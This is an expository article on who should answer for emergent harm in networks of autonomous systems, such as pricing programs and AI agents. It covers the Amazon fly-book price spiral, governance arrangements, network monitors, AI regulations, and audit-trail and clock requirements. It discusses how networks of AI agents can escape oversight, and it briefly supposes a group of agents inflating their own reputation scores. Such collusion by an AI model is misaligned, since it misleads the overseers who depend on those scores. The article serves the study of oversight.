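# Accountability for unintended emergent behaviour in networked autonomous systems

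## What emergent behaviour is and why it can leave no one responsible

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include share-trading programs, pricing software, driverless cars, the equipment that balances an electricity grid, and AI agents, which use a language model to plan, act through software tools and react to the results. Many of these systems now share a market, a road or a computer network, and each one responds to what the others do. Each system in such a network is a component. The person or organisation that puts a component to work and sets its task is its deployer, and whoever runs the shared medium, such as an exchange or an online marketplace, is the network operator.

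Emergent behaviour is a pattern that components produce by interacting and that none of them shows when run alone. *Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016), a study of air traffic, uses nearly the same definition. Its main example is a welcome one, safety, which arises from the way aircraft, pilots and control towers work together and which none of them possesses alone. Traffic jams are a familiar unwelcome example. Studying drivers and cars one at a time does not explain congestion, as *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* (Kaloudi and Li, 2021) points out.

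Some writers define emergent behaviour partly by surprise. Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, describes it as unexpected and hard to predict from the components. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby says such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, though it may still help to treat them as different in kind. Surprise depends on the observer, so the philosopher Mark Bedau left it out of his classification, which Blom and colleagues set out. He classifies emergence by how one could derive the pattern from the parts. It is "resultant" if reasoning alone is enough, "weak" if one has to simulate the parts and watch the pattern unfold, and "strong" if the pattern cannot be derived at all. His one example of strong emergence is consciousness.

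The distinction between resultant and weak emergence matters for responsibility because it affects what a careful deployer could have known beforehand. Blom and colleagues describe a plan for a runway that taxiing aircraft would often cross while others were taking off, with an alarm to warn the controller of conflicts. Analysts first used fault trees and event trees, diagrams that link an accident to individual failures, and concluded that the alarm would reduce risk significantly. A simulation of pilots, controllers and equipment acting together over time found only a small benefit. In most cases where the alarm left the controller time to warn a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the danger and begun to respond. The alarm also often failed to prevent an accident when the pilots had missed the danger and time was short. A diligent engineer could therefore have checked every part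 of the design and still overestimated its safety.

To identify emergent behaviour, an investigator needs to rule out three similar problems. One is component failure, where something is broken. If a car crashes because its maker fitted the brakes badly, the maker may be at fault, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes. A component failure can spread. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes chains in which one AI agent passes on an error and the next accepts it as valid, but such a chain still has a first mistake. The report reserves the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step.

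An outside attack differs from unintended emergent behaviour because somebody wanted the result. Kaloudi and Li count attacks as emergent misbehaviour, since a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers exists only when the computers act together. For oversight, it makes more sense to treat attacks separately, because there is a culprit to look for. Designed coordination is also intentional, as when sellers agree to fix prices or one party runs dozens of accounts that pose as independent traders. It can be very hard for an outsider to tell designed coordination from emergent behaviour. Pricing programs can settle on high prices merely by reacting to one another, and the resulting price chart may look just like a cartel's.

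### Two booksellers on Amazon

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the listing daily until he worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. UPI (2011) reported the same multipliers.

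Applying those rules to the first price gives this sequence:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| Second | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| Third | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

The last figure is within two dollars of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw, so he almost certainly had the rules right. Each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589). At one round a day, a price doubles roughly every three days, and a $135 book passes $23 million in about seven weeks. The listing peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

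Neither pricing rule makes prices keep rising on its own. If a rival holds its price at $100, profnath's program moves to $99.83 and bordeebook's moves to $127.06, and both stay there. If two programs both followed profnath's rule, their prices would slowly fall. Prices keep rising only when the product of the two programs' multipliers is greater than 1, which depends on both rules.

Eisen also suggested why each rule might make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. He guessed that Bordeebook did not have a copy. Its customer rating was far better, so it could advertise the book at a mark-up and, if an order came in, buy Profnath's copy and keep the difference.

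The case shows the mechanism clearly, but it shows less clearly that the parties were blameless. Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on its prices, and a ceiling in either one would have ended the spiral. In Bedau's terms the emergence was only resultant, because anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted it with a calculator. But each seller had chosen only one multiplier, and Amazon, the network operator, displayed both sellers' prices without setting either.

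It is also unclear who stopped the price rise. Eisen wrote only that somebody noticed, while UPI reported that he thought an Amazon employee had probably corrected the prices by hand. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Bordeebook's new price was 1.27 times profnath's, so its program was apparently still using the same rule.

### Conditions that make it likely

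The spiral needed feedback, which arose because each program's output was the other's input. Kaloudi and Li single out positive feedback, which amplifies a disturbance instead of damping it, as a destabilising factor. Feedback can also arise without messages. Reid and colleagues point out that components can affect one another through whatever they share, such as a marketplace or a set of files, even if none of them takes the others into account.

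Tight coupling makes feedback more dangerous. Components are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly and strongly affects the rest, which leaves little slack to absorb a mistake. Some couplings don't appear on any wiring diagram. Blom and colleagues give the example of a large weather front that forces widely separated aircraft and control centres to change their plans together.

Speed also makes emergent behaviour harder to catch. The booksellers' programs changed prices only about once a day, yet the prices climbed for more than a week while Eisen watched, so even a slow network can run out of control if nobody is paying attention. Fast components leave people no time to notice a problem, as in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor any deployment in which agents act faster than their overseers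 can review.

When a network contains many copies of the same model, many components are likely to act the same way at the same time. A flaw in the model recurs in every copy, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes. Buying models from different suppliers may help less than hoped. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from test questions, not behaviour in a live network, so it is more a reason for suspicion than a measure of the danger.

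None of these conditions is itself a failure, and a network can have several and run well for years. The full combination is still uncommon among AI agents. Reid and colleagues consulted industry practitioners in Australia and elsewhere and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connected agents into larger systems, and often only one agent was active at a time. Trading and pricing programs have interacted for far longer.

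### Who must act, and who must answer

Suppose the two programs had been pricing a scarce medicine, and patients had gone without it. People would ask who should have been watching, who had the power to stop the spiral, and who must fix the arrangement to prevent another one. These are all parts of a forward-looking question about duties. The backward-looking question is who must answer for the harm and pay for it.

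Different parties can be responsible in different senses. Amazon could see every listing, so it was best placed to notice a textbook priced at $2 million, but that does not mean it caused the price or should compensate anyone for it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reports a similar distinction by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who separate "active responsibility", roughly the duty to see that things go well, from culpability and two kinds of accountability.

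Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies this duty to everyone who designs, develops or uses an AI system, and names regulators among those they must answer to. The system cannot take their place, because nobody can sue or imprison it. A person or an organisation must therefore be accountable, and two well-known difficulties make this harder in a network.

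The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. When many people each contribute a little to a decision, it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The two sellers and Amazon all contributed to the price of the fly book, and perhaps so did the firms that supplied the pricing software.

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. It is hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for what its machine does if the manufacturer can neither predict nor control it. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, society must then either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for some of its actions. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps are real.

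The problem of many hands can arise even when every contributor is in full control, and a responsibility gap can arise around a single machine. A network of learning components can have both. Inquiries usually start by looking for the faulty part, but that approach fails with such a network. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) draws on Gabison and Xian's work on the liability of AI agents to distinguish harm that can be traced to one agent's design from harm that arises only from collective behaviour no agent intended. In the second case, each deployer can truthfully show that its own component did what it was meant to do.

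It is therefore better to settle the forward-looking question first. Before anything goes wrong, and without finding anyone at fault, people can assign someone a duty to monitor the system. Whoever has that duty can then be held accountable for neglecting it. If Amazon had undertaken to check any price that rose a hundredfold in a month, at least one part of the backward-looking question about the fly book would have been easy to answer, namely whether Amazon had neglected its duty.

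### Three governance arrangements

How far anyone can assign such duties depends on the rules the components share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every component. An example is a company's IT help desk where one agent sorts requests, another resets passwords and a third grants access to files. Emergent behaviour can still occur, but the company can inspect and change every part, and there is little doubt about who is responsible.

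In federated governance, several organisations run components under rules they have all accepted. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. An online marketplace is also federated, with the operator setting the terms. The booksellers traded under one operator's rules, but evidently none of those rules caught a textbook priced at $23 million.

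In an open environment, components interact without a common authority or rules that bind them all. Someone who uses OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026, can have an agent check them in for a flight or argue with a customer-service system. Nobody keeps a register of which other systems the agent may deal with. Even finding an agent's deployer can be difficult. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* mentions agents that keep running after their owner has died, and owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies.

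An organisation can also be wrong about which arrangement it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with systems built to serve human customers or suppliers. If a customer uses an AI agent to communicate with such a system, the network gains a component that the organisation does not control and may not know about.

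## Deciding who must watch the whole network

The two booksellers' prices climbed in public view for more than a week, and apparently nobody was responsible for watching them. The first step in overseeing a network is to give someone that responsibility. A network-level monitor is a body that observes the combined behaviour of all components, whoever owns them. Stock exchanges and electricity grids have had such monitors for decades, but most networks of AI agents have none.

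Six parties could plausibly watch the whole network: the maker of the model or agent software, the deployer, the network operator, a sector regulator, a cross-sector public body and an independent monitor. A sector regulator supervises one industry or enforces one body of law, such as competition law, whereas a cross-sector public body would cover networks of every kind. An independent monitor is an outsider, such as an audit firm or a university laboratory, that watches on someone else's behalf.

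### Five questions for each candidate

Somebody has to decide where the network ends before judging whether a candidate for monitoring it can see all of it. If the same firms trade on two marketplaces, neither operator sees all the relevant activity. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, so no single exchange had a complete view of the flash crash of 2010.

The choice of who watches the network depends partly on whether a candidate can intervene, for example by suspending an agent or limiting how often it trades, and whether the candidate has the legal authority to demand data and give orders. A candidate may have one without the other. An operator's engineers may be able to block an agent within seconds but have no contractual right to do so, while a regulator may have the right but be unable to act before the next day. Legal authority can come from a statute or from a contract that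 every participant has signed.

A monitor needs to understand both the agents and the market, road or grid they work in, and few organisations are good at both. It also needs a reason to look for harmful patterns. A candidate that profits from such a pattern, or would have to pay for finding one, will probably look less hard.

Suppose forty firms each run one AI agent on an online marketplace for machine parts. Buying and selling agents negotiate privately in pairs, and the marketplace operator takes a percentage of every sale. Prices begin to rise together, although no firm has told its agent to cooperate with rivals' agents.

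| Candidate | Sees the whole? | Can intervene? | Has the skill? | Has a reason to look? | Has legal authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | No, only agents that use its model | Can change or withdraw its model | In its model, not in the parts trade | Some, to protect its name | Only under its customers' contracts |
| Deployer (any one of the forty) | No, only its own agent's deals | Can stop its own agent | In its own business | Little, if its profits are rising | Over its own agent |
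| Marketplace operator | Yes, within this marketplace | Yes, at once | Usually | Mixed, since it earns more when prices rise | Under terms that every firm accepts |
| Competition regulator | Only after it asks for data | Yes, but slowly | In markets, less so in agents | Yes | Yes, within competition law |
| Cross-sector public body | Only if a law gives it data | Only if a law gives it powers | Would have to build it | Yes | Only if legislators grant it |
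| Independent monitor | Yes, if the operator shares data | No, it can only report | Yes, if well chosen | Depends on who pays | None of its own |

These judgements assume a typical marketplace, and the details could change them. For example, a single maker that hosted all forty agents might see almost as much as the operator.

No candidate does well on every question, but some weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A body that lacks skill can hire experts, and a contract or statute can give it access to data and the authority to act. A bad incentive is harder to fix, because the body that has it also decides how closely to look. The operator comes closest to doing well on every question, and its main weakness is that it profits from rising prices. The competition regulator has the right motive and strong powers but would learn of the problem late. For this marketplace, it would make sense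 to give the operator a written duty to watch continuously and to let the regulator inspect what the operator saw and how it responded.

### How control leaves the deployer

A single deployer does badly in the table partly because the marketplace is federated. Reid and colleagues examined how a deployer's control changes across the three governance arrangements. For each type of failure, they list possible controls and who could apply them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the study in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

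Under singular governance, the deployer can apply all the controls itself, but it may still miss an emergent failure if it checks its agents only one at a time.

Under federated governance, some controls belong to the shared framework. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 in a marketplace, then lowers the limit to the $10,000 it had intended. The agent checks its limit only once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the deal involves another organisation, the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel, but the marketplace would have to provide it.

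A deployer may have full sight of its own agents but be unable to see the wider pattern they may be part of, which Reid and colleagues call a "population-scale monitoring gap". The deployer can't close this gap by being more diligent, because the fault is in the interactions between agents. They suggest that participants build shared monitoring, which would combine their data into measures of the whole population of agents, and that the framework require participants to tell one another about incidents. In the machine-parts marketplace, the combined data would show forty agents paying or charging a little more each week, while each firm's own data would show only one.

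In an open environment, agents do not interact through a platform, so there is no operator to monitor them and no obvious place to do it from. Reid and colleagues mention possible substitutes, such as combining data that organisations volunteer or using statistical methods that work from a partial view, but consider these at an early stage. Some shared services already offer a partial view. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, its bank and the customer's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network might therefore notice thousands of agents buying the same product at once, though it would not see the messages that led to the purchases.

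Deployers choose whether to put an agent in an open environment. They can keep it out, or allow it so few actions that it can do little damage there. Such limits suit a customer-service agent that gives standard answers, but they remove most of the value of a general-purpose assistant.

Reid and colleagues built their framework from published research and conversations with practitioners, and they deliberately make no policy recommendations. They argue convincingly that monitoring is missing, but older networks provide better evidence on whether a monitor would succeed.

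### Monitors that already exist

US stock exchanges are network operators, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires them to enforce trading rules on their members. They can demand a member's records, fine it or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, supervises the exchanges. Many exchanges also pay the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers, to look for suspicious trading that spans several exchanges. Much of this surveillance is designed to catch people who manipulate prices or break other rules, so it may miss a harmful pattern that arises when every trader follows the rules.

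North American electricity grids have reliability coordinators, each responsible for a large area in which many companies generate and transmit power. A coordinator monitors conditions that no single company can see. It can also order a company to change its operations, and the company must comply unless the order is physically impossible or would break the law, endanger people or damage equipment. No monitor of AI agents has a comparable combination of visibility and authority.

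Even so, appointing a coordinator is not enough. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the coordinator for the part of Ohio where it began, relied on a program that estimated the state of the grid every few minutes. An analyst turned off the program's automatic trigger to fix a problem and forgot to turn it back on. The program was not fully working again until minutes before the grid collapsed. Reliability standards were also voluntary at the time, and Congress passed an Act in 2005 to make them enforceable.

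Central banks offer the closest model for dealing with harm that occurs even though no single part did wrong. Microprudential supervisors check whether each bank is sound, while macroprudential supervisors watch the financial system as a whole. Checking each bank is not enough, as Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, explained in a 2000 speech. A bank that becomes more cautious in a downturn may be acting sensibly, but if every bank does the same, they may all end up worse off.

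In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for macroprudential oversight, with a statutory duty to look for risks to the whole financial system. It can direct the two main financial regulators to use certain tools, and it can make recommendations that they must either follow or explain why they haven't. In 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. Any one of those loans might have been safe, but the committee was concerned about what would happen to the economy if too many households carried so much debt at once.

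The powers of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee do not cover everyone who can destabilise the financial system. In September 2022 UK government bond prices fell sharply, and pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to these bonds had to sell them to raise cash. Their sales pushed prices down further, which forced more sales. The committee had looked into the funds' exposure in 2018, but other regulators supervised the funds, some of them abroad. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the cycle of forced sales.

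Macroprudential oversight would also be harder to apply to AI agents than to banks. Banks need licences and file regular returns, so the overseer knows who they are and roughly what they hold. Reid and colleagues point out that anyone can deploy an agent. Such oversight therefore fits best where agents must register before taking part, as an exchange or marketplace could require.

### What current AI rules assign

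The EU AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and fewer on deployers. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. EU legislators have postponed these duties, so they do not yet apply.

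The Act addresses interactions one system at a time. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from contact with other systems. Providers must keep monitoring high-risk systems after selling them and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. Forty providers might therefore each have to study the same network from their own position, but the Act gives nobody a duty to combine the results. In any case, trading in machine parts is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act's duties on "systemic risk" concern dangers from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, not harm from the interaction of many ordinary ones.

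Singapore's government published guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), through its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the original version in Davos on 22 January, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Organisations may choose whether to follow the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. BISI, a British research institute, objected in *Agentic AI* that the framework left open questions about systemic risks beyond single organisations.

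IMDA has since addressed part of that objection. In May 2026 it issued version 1.5, which incorporates comments from more than 60 companies and adds a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. In one example, a company's customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints while its revenue-protection agent blocks them. In another, pricing agents at different companies converge on higher prices by observing one another. IMDA also warns that testing agents individually cannot predict some emergent behaviour, and that testing becomes harder when agents interact across organisations.

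Version 1.5 still offers only remedies that a single organisation can apply. It advises a deployer to divide duties with its suppliers by contract, ask them how their agents work and handle data, and reconsider the deployment if the answers leave gaps. This helps with suppliers, but a firm usually has no contract with a rival whose pricing agent is reacting to its own. An agreement between the two firms on how their agents set prices might break competition law.

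The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications. Its March 2026 paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, contains the clearest official description of the problem: harm can arise across the network even if every agent looks harmless, which makes it difficult to detect and attribute. The regulators suggest that new monitoring tools could help both firms and themselves, but do not say who should operate them. The paper is explicitly not a statement of policy.

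All four regulators agree that existing law applies to AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a firm's responsibility to comply. They also show that one agent can concern several of them. A retailer's shopping assistant might process personal data, recommend store credit, search other shops' websites and handle refunds, each of which could involve a different regulator. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* concludes that such agents expose gaps that sector-based regulation was not designed to cover. That criticism is fairer for a network than for a single retailer's assistant, where overlap seems more of a problem, because four regulators can each examine the part of a network within their remit without anyone examining the whole. The forum's joint plans for 2026–27 cover user interfaces, consumer robots and consumers' experience of new technology, but not monitoring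 networks of agents.

### Who should get the job

The rules in all three places rest largely on the view that firms should answer for their own agents. Truthful assurances about each of forty agents, however, do not cover how the agents behave together. There are still strong reasons to hold deployers responsible. The deployer chose the task, profits from it and can switch the agent off, and a regulator knows whom to contact. If deployers could blame the network, they would have an excuse for carelessness. A single careful deployer can also sometimes end an emergent failure, as either bookseller could have done with a price ceiling.

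Network operators can see the interactions and decide who may take part, so they could start monitoring sooner and more cheaply than anyone else. The EU already places a comparable duty on some of them. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including marketplaces, must assess and reduce certain risks that their services pose to society, and must pay for an independent audit every year. These risks include the spread of illegal products but not runaway prices as such. Legislators could extend the same arrangement to interactions between agents.

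The main objection to relying on operators is that they have customers to please. In 2015 two US stock exchanges, EDGA and EDGX, paid $14 million to settle SEC charges over their order types, the instructions traders can attach to an order. The SEC found that the exchanges had explained some of these fully to certain trading firms but not to all their members. An operator's monitoring therefore needs an outside check, which is why the EU law's annual audit matters. Another problem is that an open environment has no operator to take on the duty.

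A public body can demand data from several marketplaces at once and does not earn a commission on sales. Supporters of a new body can cite The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on an Australian study in which 64 experts assessed five national-scale threats from AI, including unreliable actions by AI agents. The researchers concluded that national-security risks were being missed because they fell between regulators' responsibilities. But they also found that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, which is a reason to extend those regulators' powers before creating a new one. A new body would begin without data or experienced staff, and it would probably act too slowly to halt a fast failure itself. Existing regulators are already gaining some of the necessary skill. The DRCF notes that the UK's Competition and Markets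 Authority has built AI agents that look for drip pricing, the practice of adding fees late in a purchase.

Looking for a single body to watch the whole network may be a mistake. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in US cities and found that small and medium-sized forces often served residents better than large ones, while sharing facilities such as crime laboratories. She later found that users of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems could often manage these shared resources themselves. In the arrangements that lasted, the monitors were usually users or answered to them.

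In the machine-parts marketplace, the operator could monitor deals, a payment company could monitor payments, and the competition regulator could inspect the records of both. If one missed a pattern or had reason to ignore it, another might catch it. But each may also expect another to act. The official inquiry into the 2003 blackout found that MISO and the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, had no joint procedures for handling a problem that one noticed in the other's area near their common boundary.

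Overlapping authorities therefore need someone to bring them together. Engineering X, a safety programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, calls this role a system convener. A convener gets the organisations that control different parts of a system to agree on who will do what, often without having power over any of them. For the marketplace, either the operator or the regulator could be the convener. The agreement should name who watches which data and who acts first when two organisations see the same problem.

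Polycentric governance is less promising in open environments. The resources that Ostrom found people managing well tended to have clear boundaries and known users, whereas an agent on the open internet may deal with counterparties that nobody has identified. Shared services meant to create trust can also fail. Reid and colleagues describe a reputation system in which agents rate one another, a group of them could inflate its own scores, and no operator is responsible for the scores' accuracy. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise one necessary service, a trusted way of identifying agents, but no such body has taken on the task.

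## Keeping records that show how components interacted

A monitor with full legal power to demand data may still learn nothing if nobody kept it. Eisen could reconstruct the fly-book spiral from public prices, but the agents in the machine-parts marketplace negotiate in private. Someone would have to record their dealings at the time, in a form that lets an investigator link one firm's records to another's.

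For each action, the record needs to show who acted, for whom, on what input, when, and what the component passed on. For a single counter-offer in the marketplace, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent 17, software version 4.2 | Tell one agent from its copies |
| For whom | A named pump maker, which let it spend up to $20,000 | Find anyone to question |
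| On what input | Offer 8841 from agent 23, and the price list shown at 10:02 | Tell a reaction from a coincidence |
| When | 10:02:07.318, by a clock accurate to 1 millisecond | Put events in order |
| What it passed on | Counter-offer 8842, to agent 23 | Follow the effects |

The offer numbers link the agents' records. Agent 23's record would list offer 8842 as its input, so an investigator could follow a chain of reactions from firm to firm.

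Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, wants regulators to require something similar at every handoff, the point where one AI agent passes work to another. Her record would identify the agent, its instructions, its outputs and the developer that built it. It leaves out the time and the deployer, and an inquiry into emergent behaviour would need both. One developer may have sold the same agent to thirty of the forty firms, so the developer's name alone would do little to identify which firm's agent was involved.

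### Why complete logs can miss the interaction

If both booksellers had kept perfect logs, each log would show the rival's price and a response that followed the seller's own rule. The rival's price would look like a fact about the market, and only someone who compared the two logs would see the loop. An alert engineer might have guessed it from one log because there was only one rival to suspect, but that guess would be much harder with forty agents.

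A log of messages between the two programs would have been blank, since they interacted only through Amazon's listings. When components interact through a shared medium like this, each must record what it read there, and the network operator must keep a history of what it displayed.

Investigators also need to be able to join the logs from different components. For decades, US regulators reconstructed trading from brokers' answers to questionnaires, exchanges' own records and several partial audit trails. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), this worked badly because staff had to translate the sources into one format and could link two records only if both contained the same identifying details. If a broker calls an order 512 and the exchange renumbers it 90417, an investigator has to match the records by stock, price and time,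 which fails when many identical orders arrive together.

Firms also delete logs on different schedules. If one firm keeps its records for a month and its trading partner keeps them for a year, investigators have only a month to compare both sets. The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though legislators have postponed this duty. The Act doesn't make anyone responsible for ensuring that different firms' logs are compatible.

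### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The most developed attempt to record a whole network is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of US trading in shares and share options. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* recounts that the SEC ordered the exchanges to build it after the flash crash of 2010. Officials had taken nearly five months to publish their explanation of that crash. The SEC adopted the rule requiring the database in 2012, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024.

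Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) each order's arrival, every transfer to another firm, any change or cancellation, and any resulting trade. Each firm numbers orders in its own way, but the CAT's operator links the numbers in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the chain one identifier. A separate code for each customer lets regulators follow one trader across several brokers. The older electronic questionnaires, still in use, cover only completed trades. They omit orders that programs place and then cancel, even though other programs may have reacted to those orders.

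The CAT is good at showing who acted, when, and what they passed on, but it is weaker on inputs. It holds the market's published prices, but the SEC has excused the operator from linking them to orders, so an investigator must still work out which prices a program could have received. The CAT also leaves out futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The flash crash, which prompted the CAT's creation, spread between share-index futures in Chicago and the shares themselves, so even a CAT that worked perfectly would have recorded only part of it.

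The planners of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) underestimated its size. In 2016 they expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, or about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume.

Nobody has settled who should pay for the CAT. The exchanges run it through a committee on which each exchange has one vote. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which also has a vote, complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers help pay but have no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan that the SEC had approved in 2023. According to the National Law Review (2025), the court objected that exchanges could pass all their CAT costs to brokers while keeping control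 of the budget. It also found the SEC's economic analysis out of date. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 that splits the cost evenly between the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers. The American Securities Association (a trade group) and others promptly challenged that plan too.

The same association argued that the CAT's collection of investors' personal details violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system. The SEC exempted social security numbers in 2020 and most Americans' names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details they already held. Regulators must now ask the broker for an investor's name.

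Other cuts save money by making the record less complete. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to delete all data more than three years old and to stop linking orders at an interim stage unless a regulator requests it. The SEC expected these and other changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year against the 2025 budget, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

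In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT, with funding from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would go on reporting much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* warns firms not to expect the costs to disappear, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which will probably pass them on. Still, the proposal would put one body in charge of both the system and its budget, which should at least end the dispute over votes.

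The CAT has helped catch suspects. CNA mentions a prosecution over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which someone trades ahead of another investor's large order. This is weaker evidence that the CAT would help explain a crash in which everyone followed the rules.

### How accurate the clocks must be

Suppose one firm's program cancels a large order at 10:00:00.0000 and another firm's program sells at 10:00:00.0004, each by its own clock. An investigator wants to know whether the sale could have been a reaction to the cancellation.

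Suppose the logs of two systems, each with its own clock, show a sale 0.4 milliseconds after a cancellation. If each clock may be off by 1 millisecond in either direction, the two may disagree by up to 2 milliseconds. The sale could then have come anywhere from 1.6 milliseconds before the cancellation to 2.4 milliseconds after it, so the order is unknown. If each clock is accurate to within 0.1 milliseconds, the sale came between 0.2 and 0.6 milliseconds after the cancellation. To establish the order, the recorded gap must be larger than the two clocks' possible errors added together.

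The CAT's rules require brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the time kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Exchanges must stay within 0.1 milliseconds, and the limit for orders that people handle manually is one second. The EU's rules, which took effect in 2018, are much stricter for trading firms. High-frequency traders must stay within 0.1 milliseconds of international standard time, and most other electronic trading must stay within 1 millisecond.

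If two US brokers' clocks are only as accurate as the rules require, their records must be more than 100 milliseconds apart before an investigator can be sure of the order from the times alone. A fast trading program can act many times in that interval. Under European rules, the records of two high-frequency firms need to be only more than 0.2 milliseconds apart. The SEC's November proposal would carry over the US clock requirements and extend some of them to exchanges for the first time, according to the National Law Review.

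Accurate clocks can also rule out a suspected cause. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to the New Jersey data centres where US shares trade, so a futures trade in Chicago cannot have caused a share trade in New Jersey only 1 millisecond later.

Clocks matter less when one record refers to another. Leslie Lamport pointed out in 1978 that a message must leave its sender before it reaches its receiver, whatever their clocks show. The CAT's chains therefore put the steps of a single order in sequence even when the recorded times disagree. Accurate clocks are needed mainly for events without such links, including most reactions to a public price. AI agents usually take seconds to respond, so ordinary internet timekeeping is accurate enough for many of them. Their records have a more basic gap, because often nobody knows whose agent acted.

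### Whose agent was it?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a foundation that promotes its own blockchain, puts Moltbook's membership at more than 770,000 agents, about 90,700 of them active in the first three weeks. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could access the site's database, which listed about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner.

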